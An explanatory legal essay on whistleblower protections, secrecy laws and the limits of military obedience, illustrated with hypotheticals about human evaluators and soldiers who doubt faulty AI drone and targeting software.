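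Suppose an evaluator at the U.S. Forest Service tests AI software that will fly firefighting drones. In 3 of 50 simulated flights, the software doesn't avoid a crewed aircraft, so it fails the test. The evaluator's manager wants the drones before fire season and tells the evaluator to approve the software anyway.

### What an employee may disclose

The main rules of the Whistleblower Protection Act are in Section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices*. Under subsection (b)(8), an agency may not punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes shows a violation of any law, rule or regulation. The same protection covers disclosures about gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

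The evaluator's concern could meet the danger test even if approving the software broke no rule. The evaluator can identify the fault, the people at risk and the season when the drones will fly. Courts also consider how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen, as in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*.

The act doesn't cover every disagreement about policy. John White dealt with the colleges that taught at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force imposed quality standards on them, and White told a meeting that some of the standards were too burdensome and would reduce the courses available on the base. Within a month, the Air Force moved him to a lower-graded post for 120 days, without cutting his pay.

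The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled for White because he knew the program and colleagues in similar jobs shared his view. The Federal Circuit, which reviews many of the board's decisions, reversed that ruling in *Lachance v. White* (1999). It held that the board must ask whether a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement. Colleagues' agreement is relevant but not sufficient. The court added that the act is not "a shield for insubordinate conduct".

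In *Lachance*, the court also told the board to presume that officials had acted properly unless the employee had "irrefragable", or irrefutable, proof. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a test of reasonable belief. Congress removed it in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which kept the disinterested observer test but lets substantial evidence rebut the presumption. White had already lost in the Federal Circuit's *White v. Dep't of the Air Force* (2004), twelve years after the meeting.

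An employee still doesn't have to prove actual wrongdoing, as the administrative judge in *Elkassir v. General Services Administration* pointed out. But the Forest Service evaluator should find out why the manager is overriding the result. If the supplier has fixed the fault and the repair report is in a shared folder, a disinterested observer would know about the fix too.

### The air marshal who told a reporter

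In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals on an al Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later, it sent one of them, Robert MacLean, a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he was stationed, until early August. He thought this was dangerous and also illegal, because a statute required marshals on high-risk flights.

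A supervisor told MacLean that the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress criticized the cancellations, and within 24 hours of the story the TSA put the marshals back on the flights. The TSA later learned that he was the source and fired him in April 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified material that its regulations forbade staff to disclose.

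The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect a disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law", or one of information that an executive order requires staff to keep secret for national defense or foreign affairs. The government relied on the first exception against MacLean, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the section but only "law" in the exception, so only a statute could prohibit the disclosure. Otherwise an agency could escape the act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The statute behind the TSA's rules did not prohibit anything itself, because it let the agency decide what to keep secret.

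Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought Congress had prohibited the disclosure by ordering the TSA to write the rules. The government warned that the ruling would let 60,000 employees decide whether to reveal security secrets, when most of them would not know why the agency had made a decision. This objection is serious because a marshal in Las Vegas can't see what other precautions the agency has taken. Roberts called the concern legitimate but said Congress or the president could deal with it. The Court did not decide whether MacLean's belief was reasonable.

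After *MacLean*, a Forest Service policy against discussing test results would not by itself remove the evaluator's protection under the act for telling a reporter, but a statute might. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the agency could argue that the supplier's test data qualify. The evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting to the agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates retaliation. Neither exception applies to reports made to either office.

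Employees of the software's supplier also have some protection. A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, bars federal contractors from punishing staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to Congress, an inspector general or the officials overseeing the contract, among others, but not to the press. This could help some staff who are not covered by SB 53 but work at Californian AI companies with federal contracts. Their employer would probably argue that the danger must be related to the contract.

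### Refusing to approve the software

Federal employees who thought an order was illegal traditionally had to carry it out and complain afterward, a rule known as "obey now, grieve later". In 1989 Congress made an exception in Section 2302(b)(9)(D), which forbids agencies to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking the law. Managers had objected, and the Senior Executives Association told a House hearing in 1987 that employees should obey first except in life-threatening situations.

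Timothy Rainey, who oversaw a State Department contract for a training program in Africa, tested the exception. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he thought this would breach the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing. In October 2013 the supervisor took away his contract duties.

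The Supreme Court decided *MacLean* partway through Rainey's hearing. In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit then applied the same reasoning to refusals and held that "a law" meant only a statute. Rainey lost under this narrow reading, which had helped MacLean, because he had refused to break a regulation. The judges acknowledged good policy reasons to protect him but said that only Congress could change the wording.

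In 2017 Congress extended the clause to orders that would violate a "rule or regulation", through the Follow the Rules Act. In its report on the bill, the House described the original clause as an explicit rejection of the old rule of obedience. An earlier amendment had made the right easier to enforce. The Federal Times' *Do you have to obey now, grieve later?* (2019) explains that since 2012 employees have been able to appeal even a reprimand or a short suspension imposed for such a refusal.

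Neither amendment addresses an employee who refuses an order they reasonably but wrongly believe is unlawful. The clause on disclosures uses the words "reasonably believes", but the clause on refusals covers an order that "would require" a violation. In *MacLean* and *Rainey*, the judges treated such differences in wording as deliberate. Read that way, the clause protects a refusal only if the order is actually unlawful, as does California's Section 1102.5(c). An employee could reply that Congress meant to end forced obedience, and that few people will refuse if their job depends on predicting a court's ruling. That is a good reason to amend the clause, but the argument is hard to win under the present wording.

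Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* argues that staff may refuse orders to break procurement rules or personnel statutes, and that their oath of office arguably requires them to refuse. This is sound advice when the violation is clear, but an employee who follows it in a doubtful case could lose their job.

Whether the evaluator is protected may depend on what the approval form says. If the form states that the software passed, signing it would be a false statement to the government, which is a crime, and the law protects a refusal to sign. If the form states that the agency knows about the failures and accepts the risk, and the manager has authority to accept it, signing probably violates nothing. The evaluator would then have to rely on the MSPB's narrow exceptions to the duty to obey, which cover danger or irreparable harm to the employee but not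 danger to the crews of other aircraft.

The evaluator would have a stronger case if a rule required the test. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but it let an agency's chief AI officer waive the requirement. The evaluator could argue that approval without the test would violate a "rule" only if the officer had not waived the requirement, and even then a court might not treat a memorandum as a rule.

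The Justice Department fired its pardon attorney, Liz Oyer, in 2025. According to Wagner (2026), in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*, it did so over her refusal to recommend that the actor Mel Gibson regain his right to own a gun. A department official denied at the time that this was the reason. In a lawsuit reported in September 2026, Oyer says that the department ignored its own policies when it removed her. The right to refuse unlawful orders might not have helped her, because a recommendation can be unwise without being illegal.

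Under Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Servants Act, an official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell their immediate superior and, if the order stands, the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, the official must obey but is no longer responsible for the result, and can demand the confirmation in writing. The duty to obey ends if the order violates human dignity, or if the official can recognize that the act would be a crime or a regulatory offense. In a doubtful case, a German evaluator would therefore have to sign once the order was confirmed, and would be protected from blame even if the drones were unsafe.

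### Who enforces these rights now

An employee who suffers retaliation usually complains first to OSC. If OSC does not obtain a remedy, the employee can appeal to the MSPB and then to a federal appeals court. Congress designed OSC and the MSPB to be independent of the president, but they have largely lost that independence.

President Trump removed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger and Cathy Harris, chair of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), in early 2025. From March to October, the board lacked the two members it needs to decide appeals (Bednar, 2026, *The Merit Systems Protection Board’s Independence Is Dead*). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of many independent agencies at will. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) warned that this could bias the MSPB's review of whistleblower cases.

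Two members of Trump's cabinet temporarily led the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) in turn until the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis as its permanent head in August 2026. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* objects that the first, Doug Collins, also ran the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose staff file more complaints with OSC than those of any other agency. The office's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) calls that year one of the most productive in its history. Even if that is true, the total number of cases doesn't show whether the office would pursue one that embarrassed the president, who can dismiss its head.

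The MSPB regained its quorum in October 2025 with only two members, so it cannot rule when either one steps aside. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) reports that this happened in about 40 percent of employees' appeals from the board's administrative judges. The judge's decision then stands, whichever side won, so an employee who lost may get no real review from the board. Acting chair Henry Kerner, a former Special Counsel, had stepped aside more than 100 times by April 2026, nearly always in whistleblower retaliation cases. FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* reports further appointments, which may reduce the problem.

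Some employees have lost access to both bodies. On June 3, 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 career staff into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes them at-will employees. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) found that the order covers more than 4,800 positions. According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civil service, 97 percent are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale. Many supervise others, but the list also includes epidemiologists and other scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

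In *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (Kupor, 2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management tells agencies that Schedule Policy/Career employees cannot appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Agencies must still forbid retaliation against these employees, but the agencies themselves will enforce the ban instead of the Office of Special Counsel. Kupor says the whistleblower protections remain. The ban does remain, but an employee must seek a remedy from the agency accused of breaking it.

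Kupor has also said that no organization can function if staff refuse to carry out "lawful objectives and orders", according to the Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Under that principle, staff could refuse an illegal order but not a lawful one that seems dangerous. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026), expects staff to share less bad news if they think sharing it will get them fired. The senior official who has the final say on whether the drones fly is more likely to have lost the ordinary protections than a junior software tester, who probably keeps them for now.

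The administration also argues that Article II of the Constitution lets it fire some career staff regardless of the civil service statutes. In March 2026 the MSPB accepted a version of this argument in a case about two immigration judges (Bogardus, *Ruling eases Trump’s push to fire feds*, 2026). In June the full Federal Circuit agreed to review the issue, which it rarely does (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal trial judge in New York, rejected the Article II argument in October (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). Several groups are also challenging Schedule Policy/Career in court. Until higher courts decide these questions, a senior official can't know how much protection the statutes still give.

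### The same software in a secret program

Now suppose the software steers surveillance drones in a classified program, through airspace that airliners also use. The fault and the danger are the same, but the evaluator can no longer safely tell a reporter, because the Whistleblower Protection Act has an exception for national defense secrets.

The evaluator's rights also depend on the employer. The act covers most civilian staff of the Defense Department, even when they handle secrets. Congress has exempted the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, as well as the FBI, which has its own rules. Staff at the intelligence agencies rely on a separate statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3234. Like the act, it protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to the public, but only if they report it to listed recipients.

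| Recipient | Unclassified result | Classified result, ordinary agency | Classified result, intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Protected | Probably protected, if the supervisor may see the result | Protected, if the supervisor is in the chain of command or responsible for the subject |
| Inspector general | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Congress | Protected | Protected in limited cases, mainly if no intelligence agency classified the result and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods | Protected for the intelligence committees, if the employee follows secure procedures |
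| Journalist | Protected, unless a statute forbids the disclosure | Not protected, and possibly a crime | Not protected, and possibly a crime |

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term includes a serious problem in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

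This channel can fail when the complaint is about someone powerful. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the definition. The committees received it only after a public dispute. A complaint about failed drone software would fit the definition better, because it concerns the operation of an intelligence program.

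Section 3234 does not give these employees an equivalent right to refuse an unlawful order. An evaluator at an intelligence agency who won't sign a false form could report the order to the inspector general, and the law would protect that report. The refusal itself would be less protected. The statute also leaves enforcement to the president, so an employee who suffers retaliation has to ask executive branch officials for a remedy and generally can't sue.

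### Losing a security clearance

An agency can withdraw an employee's security clearance and then dismiss the employee for lacking one. This can end a career in classified work without any formal punishment for making a report.

Thomas Egan lost his job that way, although he was not a whistleblower. He worked as a laborer at a Navy base for Trident submarines in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and fired him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the MSPB could not review the reasons for refusing the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, and whether it could have moved him to another post. The justices reasoned that the executive branch should judge who might betray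 secrets, and that nobody has a right to a clearance.

The Federal Circuit extended this rule to whistleblowers in *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000). The board may not examine a claim that an agency suspended a clearance in retaliation for a disclosure, because doing so would require it to review the reasons for the suspension. An evaluator with strong evidence of retaliation could therefore lose the case without presenting that evidence to the board.

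Congress has since forbidden agencies to use clearances in this way. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), an employee can challenge a retaliatory decision within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review it. The panel can recommend that the agency restore the clearance, but the statute doesn't give the employee a right to go to court. This protects employees better than *Egan* did, but how well it works depends on how independent the inspectors general are.

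### Why a good motive doesn't excuse a leak

The Whistleblower Protection Act limits what an employer can do but does not prevent criminal prosecution. An evaluator who gives the classified test results to a newspaper could face charges under Section 793 of the Espionage Act. That section covers anyone who willfully gives national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it, even if they are not spying. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison.

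Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. He argued that Congress had meant the law to punish spies, not people who inform the press. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morison* (1988). It reasoned that a separate section of the law already covered passing secrets to foreign governments, so the section he had broken had to cover other disclosures too.

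Later defendants argued that they had acted in good faith. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer whom prosecutors accused of giving secrets to journalists, wanted to show that he had not meant to harm the United States. In 2012 the trial judge ruled that his motive was irrelevant, because "willfully" concerns whether the accused knew that the disclosure was unlawful. Kiriakou later pleaded guilty to a different charge. Under that reading of "willfully", an evaluator who leaks results they know are classified acts willfully, even if they do it to save airline passengers.

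Courts have also been reluctant to let each employee decide which secrets the public should know. A leak can do the same damage whatever the employee's motive, and an employee may see only part of a program. The evaluator might not know, for example, that the drones will fly only when the airspace is closed. But this reasoning depends on someone better informed acting on an internal report. It is less convincing when the employee has tried every channel and the officials in charge are hiding the fault. The act makes no exception for that situation, and the necessity defense would probably fail unless a collision was imminent.

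Motive can still affect the sentence. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst and later a contractor, gave a reporter classified documents about drone strikes because he thought the strikes were wrong. He pleaded guilty and in 2021 received 45 months in prison, far less than prosecutors had sought. The government must also prove that the information relates to national defense and that it kept the information closely held. Proving this would be very difficult if the leaked results concerned the Forest Service's firefighting drones.

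### Britain's secrecy law and a proposed defense

British courts have also refused to create a public interest defense. David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997 because he believed they revealed wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The Act makes it a crime for members of the security and intelligence services to disclose almost anything about their work without authorization, even if the disclosure does no damage.

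In *R v. Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that the act did not allow a defense that disclosure was in the public interest. It also held that the ban on disclosure was compatible with the right to freedom of expression because it was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to the police, the Attorney General or certain other officials. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him later that year, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

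The judges' reasoning depends on how well those alternatives work. A service has little reason to approve the publication of its own failures, and a court reviewing a refusal may defer to the service on national security. An officer who asks for permission also identifies themselves as someone likely to leak.

An evaluator at Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, would probably come under a less severe rule. Most civil servants commit an offense under the 1989 act only if the disclosure is damaging. They can defend themselves by proving that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that it would cause damage. This defense does not cover someone who knew the disclosure would be damaging but believed the public needed to know. Britain's employment protections don't help either, because they exclude any disclosure that is a crime to make.

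The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, first opposed a public interest defense but changed its position in its September 2020 report, *Protection of Official Data*. It recommended an independent commissioner to investigate public servants' concerns, and a defense for anyone who could prove that, more likely than not, it was in the public interest both for the recipient to know the information and for it to be disclosed in the way it was. Parliament replaced Britain's older spying laws in 2023 but did not add this defense to the Official Secrets Act 1989.

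The proposed defense depends on whether the disclosure was actually in the public interest, not on whether the accused reasonably believed it was. An evaluator who leaked the drone results to a newspaper would have to persuade a jury that the public needed them and that publishing them was better than going to the commissioner. If the test later proved faulty, the evaluator could argue that the public had an interest in knowing about a credible warning, but a reasonable mistake would not guarantee an acquittal under the Commission's wording.

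## When may a soldier refuse an order involving an AI system?

An American soldier may refuse an order only if it is actually unlawful, and a military judge usually decides that at the soldier's criminal trial, after the refusal. A soldier who wrongly refuses can go to prison, while a civilian evaluator who wrongly refuses to approve drone software may lose their job. Germany gives its soldiers more freedom to refuse orders, and its leading case concerned a software project.

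### Who decides whether an order was lawful

Two articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, punish disobedience. Article 90 covers willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, which is punishable by death in wartime. Article 92 covers other orders and regulations. Both apply only to lawful orders, so a soldier who refuses an unlawful one commits no offense.

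Michael New, an Army medic, relied on that limit in 1995, when his battalion was preparing to join a United Nations mission in Macedonia. His commanders ordered the unit to wear the UN's blue beret and shoulder patch. New said he did not understand the legal basis for the order, and several superiors tried to reassure him. He came to formation in his ordinary uniform and turned down a second chance to comply two hours later. A court-martial (a military criminal court) sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

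New argued that the insignia violated the Army's uniform regulations and that the deployment was illegal because President Clinton had misled Congress about it. The trial judge ruled that the order was lawful and did not let the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, consider the question. Chief Judge Crawford (2001), writing for the highest military court in *United States v. New*, upheld that ruling. She reasoned that if each panel decided whether an order was lawful, panels could reach different answers about the same order, and no court could review them. She also agreed that the legality of the deployment was a political question, which courts do not decide.

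Judge Sullivan agreed that this order was lawful, but he thought the prosecution had to prove lawfulness to the panel as part of the offense. Crawford's approach has prevailed, though Sullivan's would have given a sympathetic defendant a better chance. In a 2005 case, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held that a trial judge had made a prejudicial error by leaving the legality of an order to the panel. New also lost in the civilian courts, where a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the earlier rulings, according to The New York Sun's *Troops Must Don U.N. Insignia*.

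Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rulebook for military trials, courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. For any other order, the soldier must show that it was unlawful, for instance because it interfered with private life without a valid military purpose.

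A soldier who refuses an order in good faith is not protected if the order was in fact legal. Crawford wrote that even a belief that an order is "palpably illegal" does not entitle a soldier to disobey it. California's Section 1102.5(c) similarly requires that the instruction actually be illegal.

### When obedience excuses a crime

Military law uses a different test for a soldier who obeys an order that turns out to be criminal. In March 1968, Lieutenant William Calley's platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 of them. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings, which the captain denied.

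In *United States v. Calley* (1973), the military appeals court upheld Calley's conviction. The trial judge had told the panel that an order to kill unresisting captives, even if Calley had received one, was no excuse if he knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Calley's lawyers wanted a more lenient test, based on a person of the "commonest understanding", to protect less intelligent soldiers. The court thought the wording made no difference, because any soldier would know that he could not kill such captives, including infants.

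Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, obeying an order is a defense only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, the subordinate did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The treaty treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defense matters mainly for war crimes. The United States has not joined the court.

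Together, the American rules favor obedience whenever there is doubt. A soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners. But if an order is unlawful for a reason that only a specialist would notice, a soldier may refuse it at the risk that a judge will later disagree. A soldier who obeys it in ignorance has a defense, so someone who cared only about avoiding prison would nearly always obey.

The reason for this imbalance is that a junior soldier often knows less than the commander, and hesitation in combat can kill other soldiers. This reasoning is weaker when the junior soldier knows that a machine is faulty and the commander does not.

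### Two officers who feared for other people

Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn was a family doctor in the Army Reserve. The Army called her to active duty in December 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, and assigned her to an evacuation hospital. She left her unit at the end of the month, spoke against the war at rallies and on talk shows, and gave herself up on February 2. Her lawyer said she wanted to expose plans to destroy Iraq's power stations and water plants, attacks she expected to kill thousands of civilians.

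A court-martial convicted her of desertion with intent to avoid hazardous duty and shirk important service, and sentenced her to 30 months' confinement, of which she served about eight. The trial judge let her describe her moral objections in general terms but excluded evidence that the war was illegal.

Judge Gierke upheld those limits in *United States v. Huet-Vaughn* (1995). He distinguished intent from motive. A person who steals money to feed a hungry family still intends to steal, and Huet-Vaughn's reasons for opposing the war tended to prove that she meant to avoid serving in it. Gierke also held that the duty to disobey applies only to an order to commit "a positive act that constitutes a crime", and only if the order is illegal beyond rational doubt. Huet-Vaughn had not been ordered to commit a crime such as bombing a water plant.

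That reasoning would defeat many objections to military AI. A soldier who maintains a targeting model and fears that someone else will misuse it has received no order to commit a crime. The soldier's motive could still matter at sentencing, as the judge in Huet-Vaughn's trial acknowledged.

Captain Lawrence Rockwood, a counterintelligence officer with the American-led force that entered Haiti in September 1994, went further than refusing. He believed that prisoners in the National Penitentiary in Port-au-Prince were in danger of torture and murder, and he raised this with senior intelligence staff, a military lawyer and the chaplain. On September 30 he filed a complaint with the inspector general. That evening he skipped his shift, climbed the perimeter wall and went to the prison with a loaded rifle to inspect it himself. An officer from the US embassy eventually persuaded him to unload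 the rifle and leave.

The next day Rockwood walked out of the hospital where doctors were evaluating him, shouted at his superior and ignored orders to be quiet. The Army offered him a lesser punishment and the chance to resign, but he refused. A court-martial dismissed him from the service. In *United States v. Rockwood*, Chief Judge Cox (1999) upheld his remaining convictions, which were for twice leaving his place of duty, disrespect and disobedience.

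Rockwood argued that international law justified his actions. Cox found no treaty, charter or resolution that required an individual intelligence officer to leave his post and inspect a prison. The commander was responsible for deciding whether to put the troops' safety ahead of civilians'.

Rockwood's necessity argument failed on the evidence. The panel had heard an instruction that amounted to a necessity defense, and rejected that defense. Rockwood had a report of appalling conditions at a jail in another city, a general report on Haitian prisons, and his knowledge of the country's history, but no information about current conditions at the penitentiary. A military police colonel who toured it the next morning called it filthy and terrible, but saw no signs of torture and nothing immediately life-threatening.

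This was hard on Rockwood in one respect, because only an inspection could have supplied the missing evidence, and he had been asking for one. But he had given the inspector general less than a day to respond. Cox added that courts might consider the defense in another case if the neglected duty were "so mundane", and the threat of death or grievous injury to civilians so clear and immediate, that leaving was defensible. A soldier who abandoned routine paperwork to shut down a drone firing on a village might qualify.

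### The German major who stopped working on software

Florian Pfaff, a major in the German armed forces, worked on SASPF, a software project intended to make the forces more efficient. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, Germany did not join the fighting, but it let their aircraft cross its airspace and helped guard American barracks. Pfaff thought the war was illegal and feared the software could support it. In April he twice refused orders to continue working on the project.

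*HU macht Radio*, a sympathetic account by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, says that a week of psychiatric examination found no illness in Pfaff, and that his superiors then ordered him to stop considering whether he was contributing to crimes. A military court demoted him to captain. Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* recounts that Pfaff appealed, and so did the armed forces' attorney, who wanted him expelled.

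On June 21, 2005, Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) acquitted Pfaff in case 2 WD 12.04. The judges relied on Article 4 of the German constitution, which makes freedom of conscience inviolable. According to DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005), they stated that this freedom "cannot be superseded by an order". Pfaff got his rank back. According to JURIST's *German court accepts soldier's anti-Iraq war defense to not following orders* (2005), he had not needed to apply for conscientious-objector status first. He could therefore object to one task and remain a soldier.

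The court required a decision of conscience that was serious, deep and absolutely binding on the person who made it, but did not assess whether the decision was correct. Narr's pamphlet *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam* (2006), which welcomes the judgment, quotes the evidence the judges considered: what Pfaff said and did before and during the dispute, how credible he was, and whether he was ready to accept the consequences. Once he met this test, his superiors had to offer him work that his conscience allowed.

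Commentators differ on the role of Pfaff's legal views. Baudisch (2006), in *Germany v. N*, writes that the army had to offer tasks unrelated to a war Pfaff "reasonably believed to be illegal", which suggests that his belief needed good grounds. Schultz writes that the test excludes any judgment on whether the soldier was right. The court examined the war at length and found "grave concerns" under international law, without quite declaring it illegal. The two accounts are probably compatible, because serious legal doubts made it easier to believe that Pfaff's conflict was genuine. A soldier with a far-fetched theory might struggle to prove sincerity.

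Schultz objects that the judges shifted the burden to individual soldiers by stopping short of calling the war illegal. The judges listed seven grounds on which a soldier may, or sometimes must, disobey an order, including that it violates human dignity, requires a crime or helps prepare a war of aggression, but they did not say whether any applied to Pfaff's orders. A ruling that one applied would have helped every soldier given similar work, including those with no crisis of conscience.

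In 1969 the American military appeals court rejected a claim much like Pfaff's. Captain Noyd of the Air Force had refused to fly as an instructor on a type of fighter used in Vietnam. Like Pfaff, he was far from the fighting. The judges thought that letting soldiers choose which orders to obey according to their consciences would be "unthinkable and unworkable". Pfaff's case suggests that allowing this choice can work where another person can take over the task, as with most software development, though it would be harder to arrange in the middle of a battle.

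### How far the German ruling reaches

Germany's defense ministry tried to limit the judgment's effect. Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), a critical account, describes internal guidance meant to minimize how much such refusals affected military readiness. According to a passage quoted in a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2006), the federal parliament, individual soldiers could not have refused orders by citing the criminal ban on preparing a war of aggression, even if the Iraq war had been one.

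The court set clearer limits two decades later in *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (BVerwG, 2025). In December 2021, a navy petty officer refused two orders to get vaccinated against COVID-19. He later called this a decision of conscience. The judges upheld his removal from the service, which also rested on an abusive letter he had sent his superior.

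They accepted that conscience can still outweigh an order, as it had for Pfaff. But a decision of conscience is a moral one, about good and evil, that a person cannot act against without serious inner distress. The petty officer had instead assessed the risks of a vaccine and his own health. He had also filed no complaint against the orders and taken no legal advice, which suggested that he did not much care whether they were binding.

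The 2025 judgment also confirmed that German soldiers generally may not refuse an order merely because they consider it unlawful. An order that endangers subordinates is not binding if the danger is out of all proportion to its military purpose, but the danger must exist objectively, not just in the soldier's estimate. However, under German law, a soldier who wrongly thinks an order violates human dignity escapes responsibility if the mistake was unavoidable and the soldier could not reasonably have challenged the order through legal channels first.

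### The 2025 video and the Pentagon's rules

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling troops they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious. One of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, is a retired Navy captain, and retired officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Kelly's pension, and Kelly sued to stop him (The First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, 2026). In February 2026, federal judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment on free-speech grounds, and the government appealed.

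The lawmakers described the law correctly but did not explain what happens to a soldier who wrongly refuses an order. The lawsuit will not settle that question, because it concerns what a retired officer may say rather than which orders a serving soldier may refuse.

The most relevant military rule for AI weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, and it gives operators no separate right to refuse.

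A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised similar concerns under different law. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A supplier's rights in such a dispute come from its contract, procurement law and the constitutional limits on government retaliation. A soldier who shares Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons can't rely on any of these to refuse an order.

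### The operator and the unreliable targeting system

Suppose an Army sergeant operates software that searches drone footage for missile launchers. In an exercise last month, it labeled 9 of 60 civilian trucks as launchers. The supplier has since issued an update, and the sergeant's commander says the fault is fixed. The sergeant has seen no test results and doubts that it is. The legal risk of refusing depends on what the commander orders.

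| Order | If the sergeant refuses | If the sergeant obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Run the software and send its suggestions to an analyst, who checks them | Very likely guilty of disobedience | No crime |
| Fire at whatever the software labels a launcher, without checking | Guilty, unless the judge finds the order unlawful | Has a defense, unless the sergeant knew the order was unlawful or it was manifestly so |
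| Fire at people the sergeant can see are unarmed civilians taking no part in the fighting | Not guilty | Guilty, with no defense of obedience |

An order that only requires running the software is lawful even if the software is poor. The sergeant would be in a similar position to the airman in *U.S. v. Washington* (2002), who refused an anthrax vaccination. The trial judge ruled out the defenses of duress and necessity because any threat to the airman's health came from a lawful policy.

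The order to fire without checking the footage is the difficult one. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military. If the check takes two minutes and the launcher is not about to fire, an order to skip it may well be unlawful. But if the commander has a second source that the sergeant has not seen, such as a radio intercept, the order could be lawful, and the sergeant's reasonable doubts about the software would not make it unlawful.

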